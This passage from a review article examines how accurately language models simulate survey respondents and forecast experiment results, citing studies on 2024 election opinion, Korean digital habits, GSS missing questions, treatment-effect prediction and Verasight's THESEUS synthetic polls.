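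*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) tested whether models could follow opinion during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used an existing archive of model responses, collected almost daily during the campaign. The prompts included no personas and asked models to predict the percentages of voters who would view each candidate favorably and unfavorably. The researchers compared these predictions with five polls taken between July and October.

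All nine model configurations in the Harris comparison overestimated the share of people who viewed her favorably. The median prediction was about 60 percent, or 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80 percent. The errors for Trump were smaller, mostly 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had a decade of material about Trump as a candidate but much less about Harris, who entered the race in July 2024.

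Missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Harris had generally polled worse before she became the nominee, so a model that repeated older figures would have underestimated her. GPT-3.5, the oldest of OpenAI's models in the comparison, was also one of the two most accurate on Harris. Internet search did not reliably help, since the models with search changed their answers more often but kept the same bias. This is evidence that recent news alone does not fix the problem, although the study did not give different news to different personas. The paper also suggests unrepresentative training text and safety training as possible causes, but it covers only two candidates, too few to show which of these mattered. The comparison with polls is also inexact, because the prompts asked about voters in a future exit poll while some of the benchmark polls covered all adults.

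### When the simulation fits a later year

A model's estimate can also be too high for the year of the survey but closer to the next year's figure. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) gave about 8,000 Korean personas to each of two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's EXAONE. The models answered eight yes-or-no questions about each persona's use of digital services, and the researchers compared the results with South Korea's national media survey. In that survey, the share of people who had used generative AI rose from 13.7 percent in 2024 to 31.6 percent in 2025.

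The table compares the same simulated answers with both years of the survey. Differences are in percentage points, and a positive figure means that the simulation was too high.

| Service and model | Error against 2024 | Error against 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, Gemini | +26.2 | +7.3 |
| Generative AI, EXAONE | +23.4 | +4.9 |
| Short videos, Gemini | −40.0 | −58.0 |
| Short videos, EXAONE | −12.5 | −29.8 |

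The simulated figures for generative AI fit 2025 much better than 2024. The models may have been describing a more recent public than the 2024 survey measured, but any overestimate of a growing habit will look more accurate a year later. The simulated figures for short videos were too low in 2024, so they fit 2025 even less well. Gemini's average error over all eight services hardly changed, from 17.0 to 17.5 points.

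Kim and Cho then generated new answers with the 2025 questionnaire. The error for generative AI stayed fairly small, at 5.3 points for Gemini and 11.7 for EXAONE, but Gemini's average error rose to 19.4 points, largely because of the short-video question. It described these videos with a term that Koreans associate with subscription services such as Netflix, so the models apparently did not count clips on YouTube or Instagram. When the researchers replaced the term and named the apps in a separate experiment, Gemini's simulated use rose from 31.6 to 76.8 percent. Without this question, Gemini's average error would have been 12.3 points in 2025, compared with 13.7 in 2024. Matching the year therefore helped slightly at best, and had less effect on the error than the ambiguous term did.

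The researchers cannot say why the models overestimated the use of AI in 2024. Gemini's published training cutoff is January 2025, after the 2024 interviews, so its training data may have reflected later, wider use. Another language model wrote the personas' life stories in early 2026 and might have included habits more recent than 2024. Both models might also predict fast adoption for new technologies in general.

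### Security practitioners before and after the cutoff

If missing information were the main problem, a simulation should become less accurate for years after the training cutoff. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, looked for this drop using annual surveys of people who work in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks. The surveys ran from 2017 to 2025, with none available for 2020, and asked about topics such as tools, staffing and automation. The researchers had seven models estimate the percentage of practitioners choosing each answer in a given year, repeating each simulation ten times. They included GPT-3.5 because its 2021 cutoff left several survey years on either side.

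The researchers measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and equals zero when they are identical. The models matched the surveys poorly in every year, and no better before their training cutoffs than after them. Their answers hardly followed changes in the surveys. Each model gave similar percentages when the researchers repeated a prompt, so random variation does not explain the mismatch.

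Training cutoffs may still matter. A simulation that is already inaccurate before its cutoff can't get much worse after it, so this test could easily miss a real effect. The models were also fairly old, and two were very small. The results do show that simulations can be inaccurate even for surveys from before the training cutoff. These surveys are specialized, and the training data may have contained too little about them for the models to distinguish one year from another.

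### Expert ratings after a political shock

*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) reports much better results in a case where the models' ignorance of an event was an advantage. In early 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) coordinated mass layoffs at federal agencies, and Wu asked whether the layoffs had hit agencies with a liberal reputation. The best existing ratings came from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. A new survey would have been unreliable because respondents would have known which agencies had layoffs. Models released before the layoffs could not have known this.

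Wu took 123 agencies and asked three openly available models which agency in each possible pair people perceived as more liberal. That made 7,503 pairs, and each model judged every pair three times. Wu turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking items from pairwise contests:

log(P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)) = λᵢ − λⱼ

Here λᵢ is agency i's score. If one agency scores 1 point higher than another, the model should choose it about 73 percent of the time. The scores correlated with the 2014 ratings at 0.90 for Meta's Llama 3.3, 0.82 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 0.80 for Mistral Small 3. They also predicted which agencies had layoffs, even after Wu accounted for each agency's budget and number of staff.

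This success is compatible with the failure on Ukraine because rating an agency is a different task from predicting public opinion. An expert who rates the Environmental Protection Agency as liberal is describing its reputation, regardless of their own opinion of it. Journalists have written about such reputations for decades, and experts broadly agree on them, so researchers can combine the ratings into one score per agency and treat disagreement as noise. Pollsters, by contrast, want to measure disagreement. Correlation with the 2014 ratings is also a more lenient test than error in percentage points. Political scientists had published those ratings by 2018, so the training data may have included them.

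Wu similarly proposes using a model in place of experts only when there is good reason to think that the quantity matters for the outcome, and when researchers could have surveyed experts before the shock but cannot now. A reaction to the shock itself fails the second condition because nobody could have surveyed it beforehand. Wu also used Llama to rate how strongly people associate each agency with producing and spreading knowledge. This rating predicted the layoffs too, but there is no earlier expert survey to check it against.

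### Why published cutoffs are weak controls

Many of these comparisons depend on knowing when a model's information ends. Developers publish a cutoff date mainly to warn users that later information may be missing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past that date. A researcher who tests the model on an event from those months may mistake recall for prediction. The model's release date is a safer limit, if the developer does not change the model afterwards and the model cannot get newer information through search or its instructions.

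A model's knowledge can also end long before its published cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of how to test financial forecasts on past data, found that Llama 3.3's factual accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its published cutoff is December 2023. An event from 2022 may be as new to such a model as one from 2024, so comparing its accuracy before and after the published cutoff could show no difference even if missing information caused large errors. Llama 3.3 also gave Wu the highest correlation. Its release date rules out knowledge of the layoffs, but its information about the agencies may be several years older than Wu assumed.

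Asking the model what it knows does not solve the problem. In the same study, GPT-5 answered 76 percent of the test facts correctly but claimed to know only 38 percent. Telling it to answer as of a past date reduced its claims of prior knowledge from 39 percent to 1 percent but barely changed its accuracy. A researcher who tells a current model to answer as an American in 2021 therefore cannot assume that it will ignore what happened later.

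The most reliable way to rule out recall is to record the predictions before the real answers exist, as Verasight did for the 2026 Senate races. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, did the same for an annual survey of the Baltimore area. In July 2026, before interviewing began, they publicly registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions that were new to the survey. The order of the questions by predicted average answer was fairly close to the real order, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Most of the questions concerned everyday matters, such as neighborhood businesses and how often people open their windows, so the study mainly tested predictions for questions that had not been asked before, and it provides little evidence of how well a model can predict reactions to news.

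## What happens when no survey has asked the question before?

Researchers can simulate an unasked question by hiding some of a survey's questions from a model and comparing its predictions with people's actual answers. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, did this with the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American opinion since 1972. They used 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions up to 2021 and reduced each answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree.

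### Missing answers, missing years and missing questions

Kim and Lee's model predicts how a person would answer a question in a given year, rather than playing the part of that person. It represents the question, the person and the year as lists of 50 numbers each. The question's numbers come from Alpaca-7B, a small, openly available language model, which gives similar numbers to questions with similar meanings. The numbers for each person and year start out random, and training adjusts them to help reproduce the survey answers, so people who answer alike end up with similar numbers. Further layers combine the three lists into the probability that the person would agree with the question in that year. A weighted average over people gives the population estimate. Training leaves Alpaca unchanged, so this is a limited form of fine-tuning on survey data.

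The researchers hid about a tenth of the data at a time, in three ways. They hid single answers at random, as if some people had skipped a question. They hid all the answers to a question in one year, as if the survey had left it out that year. They also hid every answer to a question in every year, so that the model had only the question's wording.

| What the model had to predict | Individual score (AUC) | Correlation with real population shares | Estimates within 5 points |
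|---|---|---|---|
| A skipped answer | 0.868 | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| A question in a missing year | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| A question missing from every year | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The model's estimates for years when the GSS had not asked a question were also nearly as close to other organizations' polls as actual GSS results were. Kim and Lee compared the estimates with polls in which other organizations had asked the same questions in those years, and found an average difference of 12.0 points. In years when the GSS did ask, its results differed from the other polls by 11.2 points.

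Accuracy fell sharply when a question was missing from every year. Only 34 percent of the estimates came within 10 points of the real share. For comparison, if real shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, always guessing 50 would come that close 20 percent of the time. The model can use answers from other years to estimate how many people agree and what kinds of people they are, since both usually change slowly. Without those answers, it has to infer both from the question's wording.

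The language model contributes little when other people's answers to the question are available. Matrix factorization, which fills gaps from patterns in the answers without using the question's wording, scored 0.856 on skipped answers, almost as high as Kim and Lee's model. The choice of language model matters much more when only the wording is available. With RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller model, the score on missing questions was only 0.573.

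A current model might therefore do better than Alpaca, which dates from 2023. But when Kim and Lee gave the much larger GPT-4o a person's traits and ten of that person's other answers, it predicted 70.3 percent of missing answers correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for their own model. Those ten answers were the ones most strongly correlated with the missing answer, and nobody could identify them for a question that no survey had asked.

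### Why a similar question is a mild test

The hidden questions were unasked only in a limited sense, since the GSS had already included them. The GSS usually includes several related questions on a subject, and Kim and Lee chose the hidden tenth at random, not by subject, so most of the questions related to a hidden one would usually have stayed in the training data. A model predicting a person's opinion on climate change, for example, may already have that person's answers about environmental policy and can base its prediction on them.

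The model has fewer related answers to draw on when a question covers a new subject. Kim and Lee say that their test does not establish how well the model would predict opinions on subjects the GSS has never covered, such as K-pop. The model scored low on missing questions even with related answers available, which is more worrying than a low score on a harder test would be.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a single survey despite its title. The survey was a telephone poll of 1,206 people after Taiwan's elections in January 2024. The researchers gave three openly available models each person's demographic traits and answers to 28 questions, then asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 others. They deliberately ensured that each of the 14 had at least one related question among the 28. The prompt also included the distribution of answers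 in the population, so the models did not have to estimate the level of support themselves.

Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 46.6 percent of the time. The best language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, was right 52.1 percent of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 58.3 percent after training on data from about 960 people who had answered the target questions. Qwen3.5 therefore improved on the simple guess by about half as much as the random forest did.

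The three language models did best on opinions closely tied to party. They matched an average of 67 percent of answers about which party would do most to improve welfare, slightly more than the random forest. They did worst on Taiwan's central political dispute, where people placed themselves on a scale from 0 for independence to 10 for unification with China. They matched 23 percent of these answers, compared with 56 percent for the random forest.

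An exact match is harder on an 11-point scale, but the random forest was tested on the same scale. The language models were also given each person's answers about national identity and about how quickly Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. Two of the three models produced predictions that were more spread out along the scale than people's actual answers. Knowing which way a person leans was apparently not enough to predict how far along the scale they would place themselves, whereas the random forest could learn that relationship from other people's answers.

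### When the human answers are surprising

Related questions can also mislead a model if people's answers to the new question break the usual pattern. *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) compared models' answers with those of 420 software developers and designers in Silicon Valley. The 25 survey questions covered ethics, politics and work, and as far as the researchers knew, many had never appeared in a survey before.

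The models matched the developers' demographics and their balanced view of technology's effect on democracy, but missed the results that had surprised the researchers. In the human survey, 74 percent of developers said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with only about 30 percent of the synthetic developers. Political centrists were the least concerned about ethical problems in the human survey, whereas the models portrayed them as the voice of reason. The models' answers were generally closer to one another than to the human answers.

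Agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on much of the same text can share a mistaken expectation. Before the survey, the researchers also expected most developers to refuse an unethical order, as the models did.

The study cannot show how often models fail on new questions, because the researchers picked these results for being surprising. Any forecaster who relied on conventional wisdom would have missed them, even one who was right about most other new questions. The method also differed from the silicon sampling in earlier studies. The researchers uploaded the questionnaire to a chatbot and asked for 420 completed surveys in batches, without supplying a persona for each respondent. They dropped one of the five models, DeepSeek, partly because it repeated answers word for word.

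Some of the paper's comparisons are also inconsistent. It reports that no more than half of the simulated developers agreed, with any model, that a chief executive's views shape products, but later reports that at least 75 percent agreed with every model. It also describes the models' answers on ethical choices as varying dramatically, although it puts all of them at roughly 30 percent on the restrictive feature. The general pattern is plausible, but the individual figures need replication.

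### Predicting the results of new experiments

Predictions of experimental results are the best evidence that models can handle questions nobody has asked. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, such as two arguments for a policy, and then ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers.

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as a range of Americans would after reading each text, then subtracted one group's average simulated answer from the other's to predict the effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. For unpublished studies, which could not have been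 in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90, so recall cannot explain the result.

The final version appeared in *Nature* as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and confirms that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, by about twofold according to the economist Steve Bickley's commentary on the study (2026).

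GPT-4 also did less well outside ordinary survey experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested it on 15 megastudies, which each compare many interventions in one large experiment. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis and colleagues note that the 2024 version of the Ashokkumar paper reported low correlations for field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, and for differences in effects between demographic groups.

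Other researchers have found similar strengths and weaknesses. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, and the combined forecasts of 119 human experts at 0.87. GPT-3.5's correlated at only 0.07, so an older model's failure is weak evidence about newer models. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments, with worse results on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But they drew the experiments from well-known economics publications, so a model may have remembered some of the results.

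The most recent test, Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), used newer models and stricter controls. Vivalt gave models the public plans of experiments, mostly randomized trials in economics, and asked how large each effect would be. The results first became public after the models' reported training cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome on which people are evenly split. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

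Astra's mean squared error was also about half that of always predicting no effect. The line relating its forecasts to the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal, so language models do not inevitably exaggerate effects twofold, as GPT-4's simulations did. Each forecast came with a range that should have contained the result 80 percent of the time, and for five of the six models it did so 75 to 83 percent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so the ranges also helped show which forecasts were less reliable.

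A few results might have leaked into the training data despite the cutoffs. To check whether this could explain the models' success, Vivalt removed the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, up to about half the sample. The models still did better than the average-effect benchmark on the rest. Vivalt's results are strong evidence that models can predict new results, but the models made forecasts from a detailed study plan rather than answering as synthetic respondents. Experiments with detailed plans may also be easier to forecast than others.

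### Why differences are easier than levels

Simulations can do well on experiments despite large errors on missing GSS questions because a treatment effect is a difference, and some errors cancel when one simulated answer is subtracted from another. Suppose real support for a policy is 40 percent in one group and 46 percent in a group that has read an argument for it. A simulation that returns 60 and 66 percent overstates both levels by 20 points but gets the 6-point effect right.

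More generally, if the simulation's error is e₁ for one group and e₂ for the other, its error on the difference is e₂ − e₁. The two errors are often similar because the personas, question, answer scale and model are all the same, and only the text differs. If both errors average zero over many experiments and have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the error in the difference is

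σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With σ = 15 points and ρ = 0.98, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 3 points. With ρ = 0.5 it is 15 points, the same as for a single level, and with uncorrelated errors it is 21 points. Subtraction therefore helps only when the errors are strongly correlated. It also doesn't correct exaggeration, because if a model doubles every effect, the difference will still be twice its true size.

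Doubling every predicted effect changes neither the effects' ranking nor their correlation with the real effects, which is how GPT-4's predictions could correlate so strongly with the real effects and still be twice too large. A researcher choosing the most persuasive of several messages may need only the ranking, but a pollster who wants to know whether a majority supports a new policy needs the level of support and has no second answer to subtract from it.

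Rankings are harder when each item involves a different question, because the model's errors have less in common. It may overestimate support for one policy and underestimate it for another. Kim and Lee's correlation of 0.68 for missing questions measures how well the model tracked differences in agreement across many questions. GPT-4.1's rank correlation was similar, at 0.71, in the Baltimore test by Bafna and colleagues, which also compared different questions.

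Differences between groups in the size of an effect are also harder to predict, because calculating them requires subtracting one effect from another. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

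Errors in simulated answers do not always cancel out, even in a simple treatment effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small language models to simulate an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing climate beliefs, support for climate policy and environmental action among 59,508 people in 62 countries. They compared the models with regressions fitted to real answers. The language models' errors on individual answers were only 7 percent larger than the regressions', but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large (roughly 9 points compared with 4). Across countries, accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects (rank correlation 0.10).

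Li and Ji also chose a prompt in the usual way, by finding the one that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention. The winning prompt, which included real examples from similar respondents, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error on environmental action rose from 8 to 44 points. One likely reason is that the models tied action too closely to belief. The correlation between the two was 0.11 in the human data, but in GPT-4o-mini's simulation it was 0.39 with the original prompt and 0.49 with the winning one. All three models are weaker than those Vivalt tested, so the size of these errors may be out of date. The result still shows that researchers cannot validate predicted effects by checking only whether the simulated answers look realistic.

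### Ranking new products

Companies often need to rank product ideas when deciding which to develop. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) simulated 57 surveys about proposed personal care products. In the original surveys, 9,300 people had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy one of the products. The products were new, although the question about them was standard.

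The researchers gave the model a persona and a slide describing the product. In the simplest version, the model replied with a number on a five-point scale. In their preferred version, it wrote a short answer such as "I'd probably buy it". A separate program then measured how similar this answer was in meaning to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. It converted the similarities into a probability for each rating.

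A survey of a few hundred people would rank the products somewhat differently each time it was run, so Maier and colleagues estimated a ceiling for how well a simulation could correlate with real ratings. They randomly split each survey's respondents into two halves, correlated the products' average ratings between the halves, and repeated this 2,000 times. The ranking score in the table is the simulation's average correlation with real ratings divided by that ceiling. If the two halves correlated at 0.70 (an invented figure), a score of 90 percent would mean the simulation correlated with real ratings at 0.63. The other score measures how closely the simulated spread of ratings matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match.

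| Model and method | Ranking score | Match to the spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct number | about 80% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, written answer | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written answer | 92% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written answer, no demographic traits | 50% | 0.91 |

When GPT-4o replied with a number, it nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. Its ratings were far too low overall, but its occasional 2s and 4s went to the right products often enough to give a good ranking. When the persona had no demographic traits, Gemini rated nearly everything highly, as people did, but it was much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

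The 90 percent score measures agreement with what people said they would buy. The surveys did not record purchases, and people who say they will probably buy a toothpaste may never do so. Maier and colleagues estimated the ceiling by splitting one set of answers, not by asking the same people again. They also tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the method might do worse on others. They work for Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products, and PyMC Labs, a consultancy, so they may have a commercial interest in the method.

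The products probably also resembled ones covered in the models' training data. Maier and colleagues suggest that the method works for oral care because the training data contain many consumer reviews and online discussions of such products. They do not expect it to produce valid preferences for products that people have rarely discussed.

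## Is novelty the cause of the errors, or a weak link to party?

Many of the new questions that models have done badly on also had little to do with party, so either novelty or the weak link to party could explain the errors. The most useful evidence for separating the two explanations comes from five reports that Verasight, which sells human surveys, published between August 2025 and June 2026.

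### A zoning rule, a theme park and six coffees

In the first study, Morris tested two familiar questions and a new one about limiting local zoning rules. On Trump approval, the best model predicted 39 percent approval and 60 percent disapproval, compared with 42 and 55 percent among real respondents. The average error across the answer options was about 4 points.

| Answer | Real respondents (%) | Synthetic respondents (%) |
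|---|---|---|
| Limit zoning rules | 28 | 59 |
| Keep them unchanged | 43 | 41 |
| Don't know | 29 | 0 |

The average error on the zoning question was about 21 points, and the model reversed the leading answer. The missing "don't know" answers explain only part of this. Among real people who took a side, 39 percent wanted to limit the rules, 20 points lower than among the synthetic respondents. Morris attributes the errors to both the newness of the debate and the lack of a clear partisan divide. The zoning question had both properties, so we can't tell from it which one mattered.

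In the broader January 2026 study, Morris and Leff invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 adults, and had GPT-5.2 answer as the same people. The average error over 52 questions was 14.5 points. It was 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. One of the smallest errors, 3.8 points, was on interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. Probably few if any pollsters had asked about that before, but each persona included the person's 2024 vote, which is a good guide to the answer. The errors were 30 points on personal experience of inadequate medical care and 27 on trends in customer service. People have complained about both for decades, but their party is a poor predictor of their answers.

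These examples favor a weak link to party over novelty as the cause of the errors, although Morris and Leff chose them after seeing the results. The method also exaggerates how much more accurate the simulation is on questions strongly linked to party, because GPT-5.2 gave one answer per persona. Suppose 60 percent of every group has had poor medical care, and the model correctly assigns that answer a 60 percent probability for every persona. If it gives the most likely answer each time, the simulated figure will be 100 percent. The 40-point error would come from taking only the most likely answer from each persona.

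*LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior* (Morris and Leff, 2025), a study of coffee drinking, is the closest thing to an experiment in the series. The researchers simulated 1,519 adults with GPT-5 and found an average error of 19.8 points. In the simulation, 91 percent of people drank coffee at least once a day, compared with 56 percent in reality. The error was 18 points on a question about which of six invented autumn drinks people would most like to buy, so the new products were no harder to predict than old habits. When the researchers added each person's real coffee habits and spending to the persona, the error on the invented drinks fell to 11 points, although the drinks were just as new to the model. The persona now contained more information about the likely answer. Party can also provide such information, but for coffee other traits are more useful.

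### How THESEUS works

Morris and colleagues built THESEUS, the census-based simulation in their June 2026 study, to give synthetic polling its best chance. They took 1,000 adult citizens from the Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, filled in each person's political traits from Verasight's earlier interviews, and added the median income, racial makeup and 2020 presidential vote of that person's local area.

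GPT-5.4 reasoned through each profile and gave a probability for every answer to 16 questions. Finally, the researchers weighted the personas to match census figures on demographics and Verasight's interviews on political attitudes.

The real answers came from those same interviews. GPT-5.4 was never given those answers, but the weighting gave the simulation nearly the same mix of partisans as the benchmark. That helps a great deal when party almost determines the answer, so some of the accuracy on congressional vote is due to the weighting.

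The table lists all 16 questions. The last column is the total variation distance, which equals the average error times the number of options, divided by two.

| Question | Options | Average error (points) | Would have to change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much heard about the Venezuela strike | 5 | 12.8 | 32 |
| Tax cuts, social spending or the deficit | 4 | 11.0 | 22 |
| Would consider a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25 |
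| Deport all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13 |
| Direction of the country | 4 | 7.8 | 16 |
| Single-payer health care | 5 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Tax corporations and high earners | 6 | 6.1 | 18 |
| Pardons for January 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 8 |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13 |
| More parties in Congress | 3 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Iran operation a good use of taxes | 3 | 4.6 | 7 |
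| Likelihood of voting | 5 | 4.3 | 11 |
| Easier high-skill immigration | 5 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Congressional vote | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |

### Testing the novelty account

Morris and colleagues conclude that the method works only on questions everyone already polls. The top and bottom of the table fit this conclusion. The two questions simulated most accurately are among the most frequently polled in American politics, and the one simulated least accurately concerns an event in January 2026, after GPT-5.4's training.

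Novelty explains the errors in the middle of the table less well. The Iran operation was also recent, but the error was only 4.6 points. The paper does not say whether GPT-5.4's training data covered the operation. The two questions on military action have an average error of 8.7 points, compared with 6.3 for the other 14, but Venezuela accounts for the whole difference. Deportation and DC statehood are old debates, but their errors were about 9 points. The high-skill immigration question, like the zoning question, introduced the issue as part of the "Abundance Agenda", a new label, yet its error was among the smallest.

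A question on a familiar subject can also take a new form. Pollsters have long asked whether the country is on the right or wrong track, but Verasight used new wording with three substantive answers, one of which called for "major, disruptive changes". A model trained on results from the usual question would still have to predict how the public would divide among these answers, and the error was 7.8 points.

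A weak link to party explains more of the table than novelty does, but it has exceptions too. Deportation divides the parties sharply, yet the simulation did badly on it. Wanting more parties in Congress has no obvious link to being a Democrat or a Republican, yet the error there was below average. Likelihood of voting is not a partisan matter either, but the persona included whether the person had voted in 2024. As with coffee, the error seems to depend on how much the persona reveals about the answer.

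### Hearing about an event and judging it

The Venezuela question is a poor test of novelty because it was about how much people had heard about the strike, not what they thought of it. The question described the airstrikes, the capture of President Maduro and the lack of authorization from Congress, so GPT-5.4 had the main facts and had to estimate how far the news had spread.

Party is a poor predictor of how much people had heard about the strike. In Navigator Research's *Navigator Update* (2026), a survey of registered voters taken days after the strike, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans gave the top answer for how much they had heard. Among active news consumers the figure was 60 percent, and among passive ones 30 percent. THESEUS's personas included a main news source but not how closely the person followed the news, which was a better predictor than party.

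Opinions of the same operation split along party lines. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll summarized in *First Reactions to Venezuela Strike* (2026), 65 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats approved. If Morris and colleagues had asked about approval, GPT-5.4 could have used party to predict the answers, and the error might have been much smaller. The result for the Iran question, which did ask for a judgment, is consistent with this.

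Simulations can also get questions about awareness wrong when nothing about the questions is new. In the coffee study by Morris and Leff, every synthetic respondent had heard of Starbucks and Dunkin', compared with 91 and 87 percent of real people. The simulation overestimated awareness of Peet's, a smaller chain, by 25.5 percentage points.

### Answer options and "don't know"

The number of answer options also affects the scores. Average error tends to shrink as options are added, because the same total gap is divided among more answers. The largest possible average error is 67 points with three options and 40 with five. The last column of the table removes this effect, which moves deportation and DC statehood from fourth and fifth worst to seventh and ninth. By that measure, an average of 8 percent of respondents would have to change their answer on the seven three-option questions, compared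 with 18 percent on the other nine. Leaving out Trump approval and congressional vote raises the 8 percent only to 10.

This measure has the opposite bias. It penalizes finer scales because it counts a switch from "strongly support" to "somewhat support" as heavily as a switch from support to opposition. Neither score allows a fair comparison of three-option and five-option questions.

Some effects of question format are too large to attribute to the measure. Morris and Leff excluded the January 2026 survey's questions that let people select several answers from the main analysis because the model did so badly on them. Of the 77 options in those questions, 27 were chosen by more than 5 percent of real respondents but fewer than 1 percent of synthetic ones. Forty percent of real respondents selected one option that the model never chose.

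The THESEUS prompt is a further complication because it included guidance on how often people say "don't know". It listed DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform and deportation as topics that many Americans have never considered, and specified that "don't know" should often be GPT-5.4's most likely answer for people who pay little attention to politics. These are the subjects of four of the five worst questions.

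The instruction was reasonable for DC statehood. In Morris's *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, February 2026 Wave* (2026), 32 percent supported statehood, 36 percent opposed it and 32 percent were not sure. The issue is old, but nearly a third of the public apparently has no settled view. A question's polling history is a poor guide to how many people have thought about it.

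The instruction was probably wrong for deportation. In the same poll, only 9 to 16 percent of people were unsure on three differently worded questions about deportation. Suppose the true figure for THESEUS's question was 10 percent and GPT-5.4 returned 24 percent. The extra 14 points would have to come from the other two answers, so the average error across the three answers would be at least 28/3, or 9.3 points, which is about the size of THESEUS's actual error.

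But the prompt can't be the only reason questions about immigration are hard to simulate. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) asked GPT-5 to choose between deporting most undocumented immigrants and giving them a path to legal status. The question had no "don't know" option, and each persona included the person's party, voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs, but the error was still 11.3 points.

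### What the attempted remedies reveal

If missing news caused the errors, adding news to the prompt should have reduced them. When Morris and colleagues tried this with THESEUS, the errors grew on most questions. The personas treated the news brief and its estimate of national opinion as instructions, and their answers converged. Missing information could still be a cause, because every persona received the same brief, while real people follow different news and react to it differently.

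Combining GPT with Claude left the overall error about the same, which suggests the two models make similar mistakes. GPT-5.4 did no better overall than its smaller version, and using ten times as many personas made almost no difference. Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 points of the 6.6-point average error to the filled-in traits and the remaining 3.0 to the language model, but an error in the traits does not produce an equally large error in every answer. For example, a sample with slightly too many Democrats would bias the estimate of Trump's approval but barely change the estimate of how many people had heard about Venezuela.

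Step-by-step reasoning helped more than any other change, cutting the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. The prompt told GPT-5.4 to start from party and ideology, then consider past vote, demographics and news habits. These instructions could help the model use information already in the persona, but they could not supply news it had never seen. The gain therefore fits the idea that much of the error comes from how the model links personas to answers. However, the September 2025 study by Morris and colleagues also used step-by-step reasoning, along with fuller personas, and found no consistent improvement. Its best set-up for congressional vote was the worst for Trump approval.

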